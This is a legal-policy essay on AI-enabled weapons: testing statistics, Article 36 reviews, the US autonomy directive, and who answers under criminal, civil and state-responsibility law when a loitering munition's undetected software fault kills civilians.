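Curley's test requires a way to count errors, including errors of proportionality. He argues that these can be counted because proportionality "is already a mathematical equation" in the cells where staff plan attacks. The commander gives one number to the target and another to the expected civilian harm, and may attack if the first is high enough. A machine would do the same calculation faster, using values that the commander could update at any time.

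Suppose a commander values an enemy radar at 50 points and each expected civilian death at 10. The program would permit an attack expected to kill four civilians but not one expected to kill six. If a second commander counted each death as 25 points, the program would reject an attack expected to kill three. The arithmetic is correct in both cases. The legal disagreement is entirely about whether each death should count as 10 or 25 points, which the commanders decided before the program ran.

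Curley accepts that these values are subjective and that the commander must answer for unreasonable ones. This removes most of his claim, because a person still makes the judgement and the machine only does the subtraction. Sari and Evans think that no formula can assess proportionality, since it depends on context and on weighing things that have no common measure. They see the same problem in the duty to verify targets, where nobody has agreed whether a high level of certainty means a probability of 0.72, 0.81 or 0.98.

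Software can still help with the factual part of the problem, for example by estimating how many people are in a building. Testers could later compare its estimates with the actual numbers. Sari and Evans would allow a commander to delegate the estimate to software if it is reliable enough and the commander also considers other available information.

### What a clean test proves

Testers need many trials to show that an error rate is low, even for errors they can count. Suppose the sentry's software faces 300 independent staged crossings and never wrongly decides to fire. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this result would be (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when *p* is about 1%. The testers can therefore say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is below about 1%.

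The upper limit on the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of trials without an error. Lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials with no errors, or about 4,700 with one. If human sentries wrongly fire in one encounter out of a thousand, 300 perfect trials cannot show that the machine is better. Curley gives no error rate for human sentries, and armies would have trouble measuring one because real encounters are rare and soldiers behave differently in exercises.

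The trials must also be independent and resemble the conditions of use. Three hundred images of one actor taken on one sunny morning are little better than a single trial, and summer trials are weak evidence of how the weapon will perform in snow. Results apply only to the software version tested, so testers must start counting trials again after an update unless engineers can show that the change could not have affected the decision to fire.

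This is a good argument for Curley's narrow conditions of use, because testers can sample a fenced strip of land far more thoroughly than a city. Even under those conditions, the enemy will look for whatever the testers missed. Buchan mentions that someone could alter a school bus so that software mistakes it for a military transport. He also warns that without a technical explanation for a system's good results, its compliance may be "more luck than judgement". Curley acknowledges that valid tests would be difficult to design, and his article does not cover the methods.

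### The American directive

Both Gazette authors saw US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 as a possible model for other states. The department issued it in 2012 to reduce the risk that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons would attack the wrong targets. It covers guided munitions and weapons on manned or unmanned platforms, but not mines or cyber weapons.

The directive's standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it does not specify what level is appropriate. Ogden mistakenly writes that it uses the term "meaningful human control". The two legal reviews she describes, one covering design and the other covering training and doctrine, are actually conditions that senior officials must verify before development and again before fielding. A legal review is a separate condition at each stage.

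The directive allows autonomous weapons outside its permitted categories if they receive high-level approval at both stages. Curley reports this exception, though he also writes that a human must be in the loop for every autonomous weapon except those defending manned bases and platforms.

The Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons in January 2023. The revision kept the standard of human judgement and the two stages of senior approval, and added the department's ethical principles for AI. Curley had wanted the revision to go further, with a ban on connecting autonomous weapons to nuclear ones, a stated preference for keeping humans in the loop, and a stronger duty to record the inputs a weapon acted on.

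### Software that nobody calls a weapon

An uncrewed vessel that only gathers intelligence may need no review under a narrow reading of Article 36, but it can still raise questions under the law of the sea or human rights law. Goussac and Liivoja, writing for the Lieber Institute, therefore favour looking at what a system does, whatever its label. If international law regulates one of its functions, someone should check whether the state can use the system lawfully. This would put into practice the wider check that NATO's lawfulness principle implies.

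Sari and Evans argue that a program that only advises a commander is not a means or method "of attack" under the rule on precautions. Their conclusion does not exempt such programs from review under Article 36, because that is a separate rule that refers to a "means or method of warfare".

The way armed forces now buy software makes legal reviews harder to time. Goussac and Liivoja compare it to buying a service, with frequent changes after delivery, whereas reviews were developed for the purchase of finished goods. The manufacturer often has the best performance data, but contracts or trade secrets may keep it from the reviewer. Goussac and Liivoja want governments to plan for access and set the points at which reviews take place, particularly when ministries are trying to buy faster. A finding that the system's normal use is unlawful should override all advice in its favour, while a favourable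 finding is only one input into the decision to buy.

Sari and Evans studied Britain, where companies increasingly use private investment to develop military AI before any government has asked for it, then offer it to the defence ministry. Article 36 does not apply to a company working independently, though it may apply when the state pays for the work, including through DIANA, NATO's accelerator for defence start-ups. A firm could spend years developing a targeting program and learn only when it tries to sell it that British forces cannot lawfully use it as designed. The ministry would then have to pay for a redesign, go without the program, or risk breaking the law.

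Sari and Evans want the ministry to decide what the law requires of AI-enabled weapons and to tell industry early. The law and ethics section of the ministry's main guidance on AI has almost 50 paragraphs on ethics and three on the law.

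## Who answers for unlawful harm caused by an AI-enabled system

Suppose an ally sends a loitering munition to search ten kilometres of desert road for armoured vehicles. The weapon has passed its legal review, the commander has stayed within every limit the reviewers set, and recent intelligence shows no civilians in the area. A software fault that no test revealed then causes the weapon to misidentify a minibus as a troop carrier, and it kills nine civilians.

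Kuptel and Williams would call this a malfunction, because the system did not act as intended. A malfunction may have no obvious culprit, whereas misuse, in which someone deliberately uses a system in a way its designers never meant, usually has one. In NATO Allied Command Transformation's *Legal Aspects of Innovation*, Gregg Curley says an *accountability gap* arises when an unforeseen malfunction causes a violation of IHL and nobody involved had the state of mind (*mens rea*) required for personal liability. He expects such cases even where everyone follows the rules, because supporters of autonomous weapons promise systems that are better but not perfect.

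Theodora Vassilika Ogden, writing in the same issue, lists three ways the law might still hold someone accountable: state responsibility, individual criminal responsibility, and manufacturer's liability, for example for negligence or breach of contract. She also distinguishes the "macro" decisions people make about the mission, the kinds of target, the area and the hours from the "micro" decisions the machine makes on the battlefield. In the desert case, the machine made one bad micro decision after people had made the macro decisions carefully.

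Some experts think there can never be a gap in responsibility, because a person always makes the macro decision to deploy the system. Ogden objects that this also holds the commander responsible for every micro decision, including errors that began with a programmer or reviewer. Her distinction between macro and micro decisions helps locate the error but does not establish who is liable for it, and she concludes that nobody can yet give a concrete answer.

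### The operator and the commander

The machine is not a plausible defendant. Ogden reports speculation that a faulty program might plead something like insanity, or an infected one something like intoxication. Kuptel and Williams reply that such systems have no free will and cannot be culpable. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) likewise treats accountability as something people cannot transfer to machines.

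To convict the operator of a war crime, a prosecutor would generally have to prove intent and knowledge. That is the standard in the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court. Curley also cites a trial judgment of the Yugoslavia tribunal that accepted recklessness comparable to serious criminal negligence. An operator who launched on lawful orders and had good reason to think the road was empty meets neither standard. That could change if the operator saw the minibus on a live feed and failed in a duty to abort.

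A commander can be liable for ordering an unlawful attack, for instance by knowingly sending the munition into a town when reviewers had approved it only for open desert. In the book Williams and Scharre edited, Mark Roorda quotes the standard of care in NATO's targeting doctrine, under which nobody should judge the decision with hindsight, but recklessness, negligence and wilful blindness are no excuse. The commander in the desert case meets that standard.

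Command responsibility is a separate basis for liability. Commanders are liable under it if they fail to prevent or punish crimes by forces under their control. It therefore applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and a munition cannot commit one. Ogden considers it unclear whether the doctrine extends to autonomous weapons. Curley thinks it does not make a careful commander liable, and relies on a 1948 Nuremberg judgment that required a "personal dereliction".

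He also argues that if a weapon obeys the law more reliably than soldiers do, a commander who risks prison for its rare failures will send soldiers instead, and more civilians may die. This is persuasive against punishing commanders who did nothing wrong, but it gives no reason to spare careless ones. It also assumes that the weapon has outperformed soldiers, which is hard to establish.

It may also be hard to tell a careful commander from a careless one. *Law at the Speed of AI* points out that an autonomous system may act without a radio link, faster than its commander can intervene, and alongside allied systems. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) notes that when an attack comes long after authorisation, a commander can disclaim knowledge of what the system did.

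The 2014 guidance is more optimistic in its legal chapter. Kuptel and Williams report that individual criminal responsibility, including command responsibility, is probably sufficient for autonomous weapons, because people will still program them, approve their use and send them on missions. But they note that this responsibility still requires criminal intent, which the desert case lacks. They are less confident in the ethics chapter, where they warn that these systems strain current ideas about assigning responsibility and ask governments to spell out how far the designer, the commander and the operator each answer for unintended harm.

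### Programmers, manufacturers and reviewers

A programmer who deliberately planted a fault would be easy to hold responsible. For honest mistakes, Curley notes that teams now write most software, which leaves each member with little personal liability. Ogden cites a participant at a Red Cross meeting who expected it to be hard to identify the responsible individual in a long development chain, and harder to prove the case against them.

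The manufacturer's liability would mainly be civil, so the families would need to show a defective product or negligence, not a guilty mind. In the United States, their claims would face the defense set out in *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988), where the Supreme Court held that a contractor is not liable under state law for design defects in military equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Curley approves of this result because he thinks weapons makers facing such lawsuits would leave the business or charge exorbitant prices, and he extends the protection to their programmers.

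The defence is narrower than his conclusion. If the contract required the munition to classify 98% of vehicles correctly, and it did, the fatal error falls within the specification and the company is probably protected, provided it gave the necessary warnings. If a coding error made the software worse than the contract required, the equipment did not conform and the defence fails. *Boyle* is also American law, so courts in the other allied countries need not follow it.

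Ogden shares the worry about innovation, though she reports that Volvo, Google and Mercedes accepted full liability for collisions their self-driving cars cause. Small firms might not be able to afford the same promise. A weapons maker also has less control over the risk, because the buyer decides where to send the product and an enemy tries to make it fail.

In their preface, Geoffrey and Gary Corn suggest that it may be necessary to shift liability for an autonomous weapon from the commander to "the agent responsible for validating and fielding" it, meaning the officials who tested and approved it. They argue that the law holds commanders liable for soldiers' foreseeable misconduct because commanders train soldiers and shape their judgement. An autonomous weapon's decision-making is already set when the commander receives it, so they consider the officials who approved it better placed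 to prevent its failures.

The Corns and Curley agree that the commander is often the wrong person to blame, but the Corns would still hold an individual responsible. Their idea is strongest when an official skimped on testing, say by accepting 300 test runs when the test plan required 3,000. Under present law a prosecutor would struggle to prove a war crime, because the official acted years before the attack and never intended it. A specific offence of reckless validation could help, but not in the desert case as described, where the testers were careful too, unless the law also punished honest mistakes. Curley's point about incentives would then apply to the testers, who would have good reason not to approve any system.

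### The state

Roberta Arnold, a Swiss military magistrate, took part in the legal study behind the 2014 guidance. Her chapter in the book edited by Williams and Scharre argues that existing rules already deal adequately with state responsibility. A state is responsible when conduct legally attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations, whether or not any individual is personally culpable.

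Unlawful harm caused by an AI-enabled system is straightforward to attribute to a state. Armed forces are an organ of the state, and both a 1907 Hague convention and Additional Protocol I make a state responsible for everything that members of its forces do. Arnold argues that the state remains responsible when a munition departs from its instructions, because a state answers for its organs even when they exceed their authority. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* also concludes that if a state organ fields the system, the attack is attributable to the state regardless of who or what carried it out.

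In another chapter of that book, Rebecca Crootof raises the possibility that, in the distant future, sufficiently autonomous machines might come to resemble private actors, whose conduct a state does not automatically answer for. Ogden repeats the point but credits it to Scharre. Even if machines reached that stage, the decision to launch one would be the state's own act.

Ogden is less convincing on exported weapons. She relies on Article 6 of the United Nations' *Draft Articles on the Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). Under that article, the conduct of an organ that one state places at another's disposal counts as the act of the receiving state if the organ is exercising that state's governmental authority. Ogden's quotation omits this last condition. She reads the article as making the state that uses an autonomous weapon responsible and relieving the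 state that built it, and objects that this should not apply to systems that learn. But the condition makes sense for a medical unit or a team of police officers on loan. A munition that an ally has bought is equipment, not an organ of the seller, so Article 6 does not apply. The buyer is responsible because its own forces used the weapon.

The buyer's responsibility does not rule out the seller's. According to the United Nations commentary on the articles on state responsibility, several states can be responsible for the same conduct or injury. A claim against the exporting state would have to identify a duty it broke, or show that it knowingly helped the buyer break the law. Selling a munition with a fault nobody knew about would probably not be enough.

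Arnold's argument addresses much of Curley's worry. If the state can be responsible when no individual is guilty, the accountability gap concerns only criminal punishment. She says herself that the term generally refers to individuals.

Someone must still prove a breach, however. According to the United Nations commentary, whether a breach requires intention, knowledge or negligence depends on the obligation. Genocide requires specific intent, while a state can breach some other obligations without any official being aware of it. The IHL rules on attacks refer largely to what the attacker expected and what was feasible.

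The ally's lawyers would therefore say that the nine deaths were an accident, not a breach. Lawyers for the victims' state would answer that the weapon attacked a civilian vehicle, that its error was the ally's error, and that better testing was feasible. Because neither argument is absurd, Curley's first condition, that a violation has occurred, is much harder to satisfy than his article suggests, and some malfunctions may leave no legal responsibility of any kind.

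If there was a breach, the ally might plead *force majeure*, an unforeseen event or irresistible force beyond its control that made compliance materially impossible. Arnold notes that a negligent or reckless state cannot use this defence, and that a state that uses it successfully may still have to compensate for the loss.

The families would have trouble collecting compensation. Only a state can bring a claim under the law of state responsibility, so their own government would have to act for them. Crootof adds that national courts usually give foreign states immunity from civil claims over human rights abuses committed abroad. Arnold and the 2014 guidance both predict that remedies will be the main practical problem, but Arnold was reporting on the same study, so these are not independent findings. Both correctly say that victims of ordinary artillery face the same obstacle.

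The importance of the missing criminal punishment is disputed. *Warfare* (2026) describes the fear that without *mens rea* the criminal law cannot encourage responsible use, and that this could encourage lawlessness. In the pure desert case there was no bad choice to deter, as when a shell falls short because of a hidden defect in its fuse. It is more worrying when a dozen people are each slightly careless but none is reckless enough to convict, which seems likely to happen in software projects with many contributors.

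### War torts

Curley's remedy comes from Crootof's later work. A *war tort*, as he presents it, would apply where a weapon violated IHL and no individual had the mental state required for a crime. The state using the weapon would be strictly liable, so it would pay for the damage without proof that anyone was at fault. War crimes law would still apply to guilty individuals.

He expects that families would receive money, commanders would not fear prosecution for a machine's unforeseeable acts, and states would have a financial reason to test thoroughly. Contractors would also face pressure, because a government that had to pay could cancel their contracts or claw back profits.

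Governments have accepted similar liability before. Crootof's chapter for Williams and Scharre describes space treaties that make a state liable to other states for damage its space objects cause, and she thinks this would cover a malfunctioning autonomous weapon in orbit. Accepting liability for a falling satellite is easier than promising to pay for mistakes in the middle of a war. Curley sees a realistic chance that many nations would agree to war torts as a courtesy to one another, but offers little evidence.

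His version also requires a violation, so the ally could still argue that the deaths in the desert were a lawful accident, to which strict liability would not apply. To close the gap for these families, a treaty would have to attach liability to the harm itself or define a violation by its result. It would also have to name a court or commission where the families could claim, because otherwise they would again face the problem of state immunity.

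### When the software only recommends

Proving *mens rea* can be difficult even when no autonomous weapon is involved. If a decision-support system instead labels the minibus a troop carrier, an officer approves the target and a pilot fires, people have made every decision. But if the officer and the pilot both honestly believed the vehicle was military, they did not intend to kill civilians.

A court would have to consider whether it was reasonable to rely on the recommendation, given how accurate the software was in such terrain and whether the officer had the time and authority to question it, as Assaad and Dorsey want. If headquarters allowed thirty seconds for each target, the officer could hardly have done better, and the stronger case may be against the commander who set that pace. Investigators can examine and criticise that human choice about how to work, whereas the desert malfunction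 gives them no such choice to examine.

Outsiders may still struggle to learn about that choice. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* notes that a state can keep all the records needed to establish its responsibility under international law without showing any of them to its parliament or the public.

### NATO's principle and the manual Curley wanted

Under the second of NATO's six principles, responsibility and accountability, the allies commit to develop and use AI "with appropriate levels of judgment and care", and "clear human responsibility shall apply in order to ensure accountability".

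The principle does not specify which human is responsible, or whether the responsibility is criminal, civil or disciplinary. The word "appropriate" is as open to interpretation here as in the American directive on autonomous weapons. An ally could satisfy the wording by naming the commander as the responsible officer before the munition was launched, and still find after people were killed that no court could convict that commander. The principle also cannot create a new crime or remove the need to prove intent.

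The practical value is in making allies assign tasks in advance. If one named person must sign the test plan, another the legal review and a third the limits on each mission, small acts of carelessness are easier to trace, especially when the system keeps a usable log. That could help justify disciplining or dismissing someone where a prosecution would fail.

Responsibility is harder to assign when several allies operate together. One may supply the software, another the intelligence and a third the munition, and each answers for its own conduct under its own obligations. If a system that NATO itself owns proposed the target, the 2001 articles on state responsibility do not settle whether the alliance is also responsible, because they cover only states.

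Curley wanted ACT to work through questions like these in a manual on autonomous weapons, building on the book HQ SACT had published. His models were the non-binding manuals on cyber operations, naval warfare, and air and missile warfare. He thought ACT was uniquely placed to produce one, and he noted that three NATO members, the United States, Britain and France, opposed a ban on such weapons. A manual accepted by the North Atlantic Council would carry more weight than a Pentagon directive, and parts of it might in time become customary law or enter a treaty.

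ACT does not appear to have taken up the proposal. A year after Curley's article, the allies adopted their six principles, which cover accountability in a single sentence. A manual could have set out in much more detail who must test, approve and supervise a weapon, and what counts as carelessness at each stage, but it could not have introduced war torts, because states would have to consent to a duty to pay without fault.
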